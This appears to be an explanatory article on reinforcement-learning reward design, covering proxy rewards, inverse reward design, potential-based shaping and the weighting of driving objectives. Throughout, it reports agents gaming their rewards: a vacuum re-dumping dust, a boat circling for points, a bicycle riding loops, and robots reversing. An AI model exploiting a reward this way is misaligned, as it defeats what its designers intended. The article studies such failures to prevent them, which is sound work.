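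Those variables may be hard to measure. A simulator provides the exact positions of both bricks, but Popov and colleagues note that a real arm would need extra equipment to measure them. A camera image does not directly show how hard the fingers are pressing. Designers working with real hardware therefore rely more on stand-ins and have fewer variables to check them against.

In an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can earn more reward by dumping the dust and picking it up again. The owner wants a clean floor, so the reward should depend on how much dust is left, but the machine has to be able to measure that.

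In all these cases, the stand-in and the outcome agree for the behaviour the designer had in mind. A brick that is high up has usually been lifted, and a machine that has collected a lot of dust has usually cleaned a floor. But the learner tries many other behaviours, and it tends to adopt any that raises the stand-in more easily.

### Features the designer did not think of

A reward can also work well in every environment the designer considered and then fail in a new one because it leaves out something those environments didn't contain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward covers the target, grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava and drives straight into it because the reward contains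 no penalty for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. This evidence is reliable only for the environments the designer had in mind when writing the reward. If the training environment contained no lava, adding a huge penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so the robot has no reason to think the designer is indifferent to lava.

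To make this precise, they assume that the reward for a run is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w* the weights she really wants. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by w*:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

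A larger β stands for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible w*, given the weights she wrote:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*)

Here P(w*) is the probability the robot assigned to those weights before it saw the written reward. In a training environment without lava, every possible run has zero steps on lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about that weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It learns about grass because the training environment has grass and the written reward leads the robot around it.

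The robot must then plan in a way that takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose each step costs 1 and the robot can take a direct route of 5 steps, 2 of them on lava, or a detour of 9 steps on dirt. Suppose too that it considers three lava weights equally likely:

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −25 | −9 |
| 0 (as written) | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | 15 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
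| Worst case | −25 | −9 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. So does one that maximises the average of the possible rewards, because that average is itself a single reward with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

When a robot plans for the worst case, adding a constant to a feature can change which route it chooses, even though this does not normally change which route is best. For example, an option whose features are all zero scores 0 whatever the weights are, so a cautious robot will choose it unless the alternative scores above 0 under every candidate set of weights. The scores therefore need a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best.

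Exact inference would also require a lot of computation, because the robot would have to work out the behaviour produced by every reward the designer could have written. One approximation is to run the written reward in the training environment and treat the resulting behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it. The robot then infers the intended reward from these demonstrations, using an existing technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

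"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The paper compared how often the robot entered lava when it took the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design. In the simplest test, the robot had a feature for lava that was always zero in training. In another, it had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training but disagreed about lava, which gave the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other. This resembles the problem of stand-ins, since a reward based on either sensor works equally well until the sensors disagree. The robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design in both tests.

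The harder tests had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and their typical values depended on the terrain. When the researchers fitted a reward directly to those numbers, the results were similar to those of the simple tests. When they instead trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on its labels, every method did much worse. Because the map had many cells, the classifier was likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

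These results are encouraging, but no human designers took part. The researchers chose the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the experiments do not test whether the model describes the mistakes people make. The model treats a designer's errors as random, whereas a person who forgets about lava in one environment may well forget about it in all of them.

The method also works only if the set of rewards the robot considers includes one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this condition may fail if, for example, the features are the red, green and blue values of each cell, because a weighted sum of three colour values probably cannot describe what the designer wants. The designer no longer has to think of every hazard, but the features she provides must still distinguish new hazards, such as lava, from familiar terrain. If lava gave exactly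 the same readings as dirt, the robot would have no reason to be cautious.

A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead.

### One reward for each environment

A designer can guard against surprises by training in many environments, but writing one reward that works in all of them is harder, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method that lets people write a separate reward for each environment and then combines the rewards using inverse reward design.

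The program treats each reward as separate evidence about the same true reward. It multiplies the probabilities from all the environments, then plans with the average of the rewards that remain plausible, whereas the lava robot plans for the worst case. If an environment has no grass, the designer can set the grass weight there to anything, because the program gets its information about grass from the other environments.

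Ratner and colleagues tested the method on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the first study, 30 people designed rewards for a route-finding task on five grid maps. In the second, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. They chose how much weight to give the distances to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. In both studies, participants saw the path they were supposed to produce and moved sliders until the robot followed it. Everyone designed rewards both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them.

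Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average across the two studies. It also reduced regret by 69.8% in environments participants had not seen. (Regret is the amount by which the robot's true reward falls short of the best possible.) Participants also found it much easier, and on the grid maps their average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale.

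Some of the improvement might have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check this, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the rewards that people had designed jointly. This reduced regret on the grid maps, but separate design still did better.

The gains were smaller in three follow-up experiments on grid maps, which varied the difficulty of the problem and had 80 participants each. Separate design took 25.7% less time on average and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With two types, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, the designer had to balance every type at once even on a single map. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in every case.

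The participants had an easier job than a real designer because they already knew what the robot should do and had a slider for every feature that mattered. The studies show that people find it easier to set weights one environment at a time, but they don't show whether people would choose the right features or know which path they wanted.

### Searching for observations and rewards together

Even when the learner has all the information it needs, the form of that information affects how fast it learns. Popov and colleagues gave their arm the distances from the gripper to the bricks, although these could be calculated from its joint angles and the positions of the bricks. Without those distances, the arm needed two to three times as much experience.

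In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) search for the observation and the reward at the same time. A language model writes two short programs, one that turns the simulator's variables into an observation and one that computes the reward. The system trains agents with this pair and measures how often they succeed at the task. It then shows the language model the result, along with earlier successes and failures, and asks for a better pair. Each search tries 30 pairs.

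They compared this joint search with searches that changed only the reward or only the observation. The three grid tasks were picking up an object, placing one object next to another, and completing a series of steps across several rooms. In the two robot tasks, a four-legged robot had to keep its balance while being pushed, and an arm had to follow a moving point to within 2 cm. After each search, they retrained agents from scratch with the best result, using ten random seeds.

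Searching for the reward and the observations together reached success rates of 99%, 99% and 85% on the three grid tasks, 48% on the balancing task and 45% on the arm task. Searching for the reward alone reached only 19% on the second grid task and 1% on the third. The reward programs had access to the simulator's full state and could reward progress at each stage, but the agent received only the grid squares around it as a flat list of numbers, with no indication of the objects' relative positions. The reward was not the obstacle on the second grid task, since searching for observations alone reached 99% there.

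On the arm task, by contrast, the raw observation was good enough, but the arm almost never earned the original reward for success. Searching only for observations led to a success rate of 0%.

Joint search did not always do best. On the arm task, searching for the reward alone reached 70%, compared with 45% for joint search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that joint search produced needlessly complicated observations, which a penalty on size could discourage. On the easiest grid task, searching for observations alone reached 100%. Joint search had the advantage of never failing completely, which helps a designer who does not know in advance whether the observation or the reward is the problem.

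The results on the hardest grid task also depended on the random seed. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the search with five seeds, two searches found pairs that succeeded 76% and 69% of the time, while the other three found none that succeeded more than 10% of the time. The searches on the two easier grid tasks succeeded with every seed.

When the observation and the reward change together, it can be hard to tell how much each contributed to an improvement. In the balancing task, an early reward function gave credit for staying in position only when the robot was upright. A later version also gave credit when the robot was partly off balance, and success during the search rose from 32% to 55%. But the later version also used a more detailed observation, so the change in reward may not account for the whole gain.

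The method needs a reliable measure of success to guide the search and the simulator's variables to build observations from. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot may not have access to those variables. The search can combine the variables in new ways, but it cannot add a measurement that the simulator does not provide.

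## Rewarding only the goal or rewarding progress

Popov and colleagues' simulated arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack of bricks. When they added a badly measured reward for lifting, it learned to flip a brick. Designers often have to choose between these two problems. A sparse reward usually describes the task correctly, but an agent that rarely succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from. An agent learns faster from a dense reward for signs of progress, but that reward can change which behaviour earns the most. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists sparse learning signals among the difficulties of specifying rewards and finds no universal solution.

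### A reward only at the goal

Suppose an agent gets +1 for reaching a goal and 0 on every other step, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the goal is 500 steps away, the best possible return from the start is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.007. A first step in the wrong direction makes the trip two steps longer and lowers the return by about 0.0001. The agent has to detect that difference to choose its first move correctly, and a little randomness in the environment can hide it.

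An untrained agent must also find the goal before there is any difference to detect. In a straight corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random needs about 250,000 steps on average to reach a goal 500 steps away, and it learns little from its first success. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state and updates each one from the estimates in the next state. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the effect of reaching the goal therefore spreads back through the estimates by only about one cell per successful run.

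On some maps, reaching the goal takes far longer. In one example, six cells form a row with the goal in the last one. From the first cell the agent can only go forward, but from each of the next four it can either go forward or return to the first. An agent that chooses at random needs 46 steps on average to get from the first cell to the goal. Each extra cell roughly doubles that number, so a row of 20 cells takes about 786,000 steps.

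Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge either takes exponential time to reach a goal or needs a more elaborate algorithm. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that either penalising the agent for every action or changing its initial estimates is enough to avoid both.

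### A penalty for every step

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe a version of Q-learning in which every step has a reward of −1 and every estimate starts at 0. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← −1 + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

With a reward only at the goal, all the estimates would stay at 0 until the agent first got there, so an action it had tried ten times would look as good as one it had never tried. With the penalty, the estimate for every action the agent tries drops below 0, while untried actions stay at 0 and look better, so the agent keeps trying something new. On the six-cell map, it reaches the goal after 21 steps if it breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered cell. In general, the number of steps grows no faster than the cube of the number of states.

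Raising the starting estimates works for a similar reason. If they all start at 1 and the only reward is +1 at the goal, the estimate for an action the agent has tried drops to 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so untried actions look better.

The penalty makes the agent search thoroughly but doesn't indicate where the goal is. Koenig and Simmons give a map with n states on which any algorithm that doesn't know the map in advance can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 steps for 100 states. Their analysis also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo any mistake.

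Many real tasks allow such mistakes, and simulators often end the run when one happens. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, without discounting, and a pit one step from the start adds a penalty of 10 and ends the run. Walking into the pit then has a return of −11.

| Steps to the goal | Return for reaching the goal | Better choice | Extra cost that would make the goal better |
|---|---|---|---|
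| 8 | −8 | Goal | more than 7 |
| 30 | −30 | Pit | more than 29 |
| 500 | −500 | Pit | more than 499 |

The right penalty therefore depends on the map. A designer could set it at 1,000 to be safe on every map, but this also changes how the agent handles small risks. The agent would accept a detour of up to about 20 steps to avoid a 2% chance of falling, even on the map where the whole trip takes 8. A designer who picked 1,000 only to stop the agent from jumping in has not decided whether such a detour is worthwhile.

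A large penalty may also fail during training. An untrained agent that wanders for 2,000 steps before it finds the goal has a return of −2,000. Jumping straight into a pit with a penalty of 1,000 gives a higher return, so the agent may learn to do that before it discovers how short the best route is. Adding a reward for reaching the goal helps, but the designer must choose its size, which again depends on the distance to the goal.

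Another option is to let the run continue after a fall, so that an agent stuck in the pit keeps losing 1 per step. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied such traps, including staircases for indoor robots. They showed that with step penalties and no discounting, the plan with the highest expected return is certain to reach the goal if any plan is, because any chance of losing 1 per step forever outweighs any time saved.

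Discounting removes this guarantee. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps and a risky one takes 10, but the risky route has a 50% chance of leaving the robot stuck for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are:

| Reward | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| −1 per step | −63 | −55 |

The robot takes the risky route under both rewards. Koenig and Liu explain that a discounting agent acts like someone optimistic in the face of uncertainty. Keeping the discount factor at 1 only partly solves the problem, because somebody has to stop a stuck robot eventually. If each run ends after 150 steps, the risky route averages −80 without discounting and again beats the safe route's −100.

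### Rewarding signs of progress

Step penalties help an agent search, but a designer who knows roughly where the goal lies would like to give the agent that information too. The obvious way is to reward the agent for moving towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) did this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, with a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward as it approached the goal and receiving no penalty as it rode away.

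Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short row of states. The move into the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. The designer then adds 3 to each of the three forward moves before the final one. Those moves now earn 2 each, so riding straight to the goal has a return of 3 × 2 + 100 = 106. Going forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can keep repeating this. With no discounting and no time limit, enough repetitions would earn more than riding straight to the goal, however large the reward there.

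OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure by an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

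Randløv and Alstrøm knew where the goal was, so they could have penalized the bicycle for moving away from it. OpenAI had less to work with because it used the game's built-in score, which had no term for finishing the race. Its post suggests learning from human players or adding a small amount of human feedback, which might have been enough to stop the boat from circling.

Rewarding an agent for being close to the goal creates a different problem, because the agent may earn more by staying nearby than by reaching it. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 on every step it spends next to the goal, while entering the goal earns it 1 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting outside forever has a return of 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the agent never goes in. Step penalties can make an agent end a run too early, and positive rewards at every step can stop it from finishing at all. Positive step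 rewards work well when the task is to last longer, as in balancing a pole on a cart.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress that prevents the bicycle's mistake. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, with higher numbers for states that seem closer to success. On each step the agent receives its usual reward plus an added term:

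F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the added reward is the change in potential, so the agent gains when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls. The gains and losses cancel around any loop because the agent ends at the potential where it started. In Klassen's example, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and back therefore earns −2 in total, the same as without the added reward.

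With discounting, the same cancellation works over the whole run. Let the run pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does before reaching it. If the run never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. A loop along the way may add or subtract a little, but the later terms cancel this exactly.

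From a given starting state, every policy's return therefore drops by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The same policies are optimal with and without the added term, in any environment and for any choice of potential. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy that falls 2 short of the best return under the original reward falls 2 short under the new one.

The guarantee preserves the best policy under the original reward, so shaping doesn't correct mistakes in that reward. On the map with the pit one step away and the goal 30 steps away, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Each step towards the goal now earns −1 + 1 = 0, so reaching the goal has a return of 0. The pit ends the run, so its potential must be 0, and falling in earns −11 + 0 − (−30) = 19. The agent still prefers the pit because its return is 19 higher than the goal's, the same difference as before shaping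 (−11 against −30).

A designer could remove the bonus of 30 for falling into the pit by giving the pit its ordinary potential of −29. The agent would then prefer the goal (0) to the pit (−10). The change helps here, but it works by altering the task, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. On another map, the same change might make a bad ending more attractive than it should be.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any added term without this form makes the wrong policy optimal for some environment and some original reward. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. For instance, the designer can safely lower the reward for any action that no optimal policy takes, but must know which actions those are.

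### Finding a useful potential

The theorem permits any potential, but most don't speed up learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), which gives the highest expected return available from each state. With Φ = V*, the best action in every state has an average reward of 0, and every other action has a negative average reward equal to the expected return lost by taking it. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead. In an open grid with a reward of −1 per step, V* is minus the distance to the goal, so a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away from it earns −2.

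The value function is also what the agent is trying to learn. A designer who already had it could use it to choose the right actions without any training, so in practice designers have to guess the potential.

Ng and colleagues show how to construct such guesses from distances and from subgoals, and Klassen's slides describe their tests. In one, the agent crossed a square grid from corner to corner. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. From most cells, an attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 of a cell, so a reasonable estimate of the value is −(distance to the goal)/0.8. Using this estimate as the potential gives −12.5 for an agent 10 cells away. Ng and colleagues tried this potential and another half as large, and the agent learned faster with either than with no shaping.

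In another test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and its state recorded how many it had. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to go directly to the goal. With t fixed at 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. These increases reward intermediate targets, like the points in the boat race, but the agent can earn each one only once because a flag it already has cannot raise the potential again. The boat's score could have worked the same way if it had counted only the first hit on each target.

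These guesses were good partly because the problems were simple. In a maze, straight-line distance can be much shorter than the actual route. Suppose a dead end lies 2 cells from the goal on the other side of a wall, but the route out and around takes 40 steps. The potential there is −2, while the true value is −40. The agent earns extra reward all the way into the dead end and loses it on the way out. The best policy still avoids the dead end, but the agent may go in many times before it learns to do so.

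Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains how such a potential affects learning by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping term and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives only the original reward but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. After the same experience, both change their estimates by exactly the same amounts, because the potentials that the first agent receives as reward are already in the second agent's estimates. They also behave the same way if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most such agents do.

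For these learners, then, shaping can speed up learning only as much as a good first guess would. So designers lose nothing by following Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the agent's initial estimates and leave the reward alone. The equivalence is less useful for agents based on neural networks, because a designer can easily add a term to the reward but cannot easily set a network's initial estimates to chosen values.

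Wiewiora's result also explains why Koenig and Simmons's two remedies worked equally well. Let γ be 0.99, let the reward at the goal be 99, and give the goal a potential of 0 and every other state a potential of 100. The agent then receives 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 for an ordinary step and 99 + 0 − 100 = −1 for the last step. A penalty of 1 per step is therefore equivalent to a reward of 99 at the goal with every starting estimate set to 100, slightly more than the agent can ever earn. This constant potential contains no information about where the goal is, but it makes untried actions look attractive to the agent.

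The same arithmetic shows why the pit was a problem. The reward for falling in was −11, which is 89 − 100. With this discount factor, the step penalty makes the pit equivalent to a second goal with a reward of 89, compared with 99 for the real one, so an agent close to the pit and far from the goal will choose the pit.

So a potential that preserves the best policy may be useless or even slow the learner down. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats informativeness (how much a reward speeds up learning) as a separate aim from invariance, and adds interpretability as a third because people may want to read the reward. Its teacher program must be given the optimal policy first, which suits an expert training a new learner on a problem the expert has already solved. For cases without such an expert, the dissertation proposes an agent that designs its own reward signals as it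 learns, partly from bonuses for exploring.

### When the progress terms are the whole reward

Potential-based shaping also requires the designer to write an original reward for the outcome and add the potential separately. Often designers write only terms that reward progress, so there is no original reward to protect. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed included some kind of shaping.

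They consider it worse than an obvious failure when shaping makes an agent learn faster but lowers the best performance it could ever reach. A designer who watches only the speed of learning will think the change was a success. They recommend reporting the return from the true reward alongside the shaped return. In the bicycle example, the shaped return would have kept rising as the agent rode in circles, while the return from reaching the goal stayed at zero.

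Isaac Sim's *Exploring the RL problem*, a robot simulation tutorial, shows how easily such terms can go wrong. It trains small wheeled robots called Jetbots to drive in a commanded direction. The reward has two terms, both computed at every step. One is positive when the robot drives forward and negative when it reverses. The other, alignment, is positive when the robot faces the commanded direction and negative when it faces away. The tutorial multiplies the two terms so that driving forward earns a positive reward only if the robot is also facing the right way.

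The robots trained faster with this reward, but when the command pointed behind them, they learned to drive there in reverse. Both terms were then negative, and their product was positive. If each term is 1 or −1, the reward is the same for driving forwards and backwards in the commanded direction:

| Robot faces | Robot drives | Forward term | Alignment term | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
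| The commanded direction | Forward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The opposite direction | In reverse | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| The opposite direction | Forward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The commanded direction | Not at all | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The tutorial notes that reversing may be acceptable here. No potential function could determine whether it is, because the designer had not decided whether the task was to reach places or to drive there facing forward. Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them would penalise reversing, but it would also give a robot a reward of 1 per step for standing still and facing the right way.

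## Turning several objectives into one number

The Jetbots' reward had only two terms, and multiplying them made driving in reverse as rewarding as driving forwards. A self-driving car's reward needs many more terms. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The reward must combine these into one number per step, even though passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will disagree about how much each matters, and the right balance may differ between regions.

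### Weights without a common unit

Designers usually produce that number with a weighted sum, in which each measurement x has its own weight w:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The researchers who introduced the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 used five terms, which Knox and colleagues report as follows:

| Change during the step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress along the route, in metres | 1 |
| Speed, in km/h | 0.05 |
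| Collision damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (total) | −0.00002 |
| Share of the car on the sidewalk | −2 |
| Share of the car in the other lane | −2 |

The weights determine how much of one objective makes up for another. The penalty for driving entirely onto the sidewalk equals the reward for two metres of progress. The penalty for wrecking the car is 0.00002, the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre. Hardly anyone would defend that trade-off if asked about it directly, but it is easy to miss in a formula whose terms have different units.

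Some objectives involve more than one unit. The penalties for breaking traffic law, for example, include fines, hours lost in court and time in prison. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers tune weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare such quantities.

A measurement can also be flawed before anyone gives it a weight. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route the car completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50%, so they earn the same average reward for progress no matter how heavily progress is weighted, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

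Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The reward would then estimate how much a drive gains or costs everyone it affects, using what people are willing to pay for outcomes that have no market price. Government agencies already price the risk of death this way. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a manoeuvre that adds a one in ten million risk of a death would cost $1.16. Knox and colleagues were surprised by how many outcomes of driving have a fairly direct price, though it is less clear how to price a passenger's fear when the car brakes later than they would like. They don't offer a finished reward function.

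### Comparing a drive with staying parked

Few people can say how many points a reward function should deduct for a collision, but almost everyone would prefer that a car stay parked than crash. Knox and colleagues use such judgements to test reward functions. They choose two drives for which people would clearly agree on the better one, compute the return of each, and check whether the better drive has the higher return.

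Of the 10 driving papers they studied closely, one had a task in which collisions were impossible. For the other nine, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to the car that crashes. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows four of the nine.

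| Reward function | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| City driving | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Highway driving | 1,357.9 | 673.9 | 0 |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |

The city-driving reward subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, the speed term offsets the collision penalty in less than 0.2 seconds.

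These returns leave out discounting and depend on some guesses, such as a 1 km trip where a paper gave no length. Knox and colleagues expect other assumptions would not change the overall picture, which is plausible because most of the gaps are large.

A reward function can rank driving outcomes correctly and still encourage dangerous driving. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

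The second test therefore asks how much risk a reward function tolerates. It looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is called the indifference point. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and it also drives half a trip before the crash itself. The distance per crash is therefore

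km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a completed 10 km trip has a return of 100, a crash halfway has a return of 50 − C, where C is the crash penalty, and parking has a return of 0. If C = 100 and the car completes a trip with probability p, driving and parking have the same expected return when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. The car can crash on two trips out of three and still do as well as a parked car, which works out to one crash per 10 km driven. For this reward function the break-even distance is always C/10 km per crash, because the car receives 10 per kilometre and must offset a penalty of C.

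| Crash penalty C | Return for a crash halfway | Driving matches parking at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | No crash rate: crashing halfway on every trip still beats parking |
| 100 | −50 | One crash per 10 km |
| 20,000 | −19,950 | One crash per 2,000 km |
| 10 million | About −10 million | One crash per million km |

Knox and colleagues applied this test to the two reward functions that had passed the first one. The reward for crossing an intersection had an indifference point of 0.835, which allows a crash on about one attempt in six, or one every 0.11 km. The reward for driving among pedestrians allows one crash every 1.02 km. To estimate the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, they multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers of that age by 37. Even under the stricter of the two reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers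 and still be acceptable. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers.

The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and distance per crash is a harsh measure when the whole task is a 20-metre crossing. But the gap is so large that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion, and few people would accept a crash on one crossing in six.

Trying to fix this with a much larger penalty could stop the car from learning to drive at all. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 10 million it would soon learn to stay parked, because that has the highest return, and it would get no more practice driving.

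Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or add explicit shaping. They point out that no fixed low penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives. In the example above, a beginner that crashes every 3 km still gains from driving if C is 20, but the same penalty hardly deters a skilled driver from taking risks. The designer could therefore start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The smaller penalty is temporary shaping and doesn't change the true reward.

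This is a reasonable answer, but they did not test it and leave a demonstration to future work. Crashes also become rarer as the car improves, so the learner has fewer to learn from just when the penalty is largest.

Large penalties can also fail because of clipping, a problem noted in Knox's slides. Clipping is a common step in learning software that limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes −1, which is no larger than a reward of +1 for arriving.

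### Eight checks

These two tests are among eight "sanity checks" that a designer can apply to a reward function, mostly without training anything. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four as a flaw in the reward function and failing any of the others as a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of behaving instead of measuring an outcome | Remove the shaping, or define it separately and use a method that preserves the best policy |
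| Order of preference | People agree that one run is better, but the other has the higher return | Change the reward to match |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people accept | Change the reward to match |
| Learnable loophole | A trained agent keeps misbehaving, and the misbehaviour raises its return | Remove the incentive |
| Missing objective | An outcome people care about has no effect on the reward | Add it |
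| Redundant objectives | Two terms count the same outcome | Count it once |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward to make a learner perform better | Change the reward only to measure outcomes better, and tune any shaping separately |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending a run or the length of a step | Write out all four and the reasons for them |

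The first check flagged the 13 driving papers that used shaping. Their reward functions encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight, pass other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues argue that penalizing fuel use doesn't have the same problem as penalizing lane changes. People do care about fuel, and with the right weight, the penalty for using it is tiny next to the penalty for a collision, so the car will still accelerate out of danger. But no weight is right for lane changes, because people don't care about them for their own sake.

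To check for a loophole, the designer can take a run in which the agent misbehaved, edit it as little as possible to remove the misbehaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the misbehaviour. This is more reliable than watching the agent and guessing at its incentives, but it can only find loopholes that the agent has already used.

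Leaving an objective out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If a self-driving car's reward covers progress and collisions but not comfort, the car gets more reward by accelerating and braking as sharply as it can without crashing. The designer may not notice this problem when reading the formula, because every term in it looks sensible.

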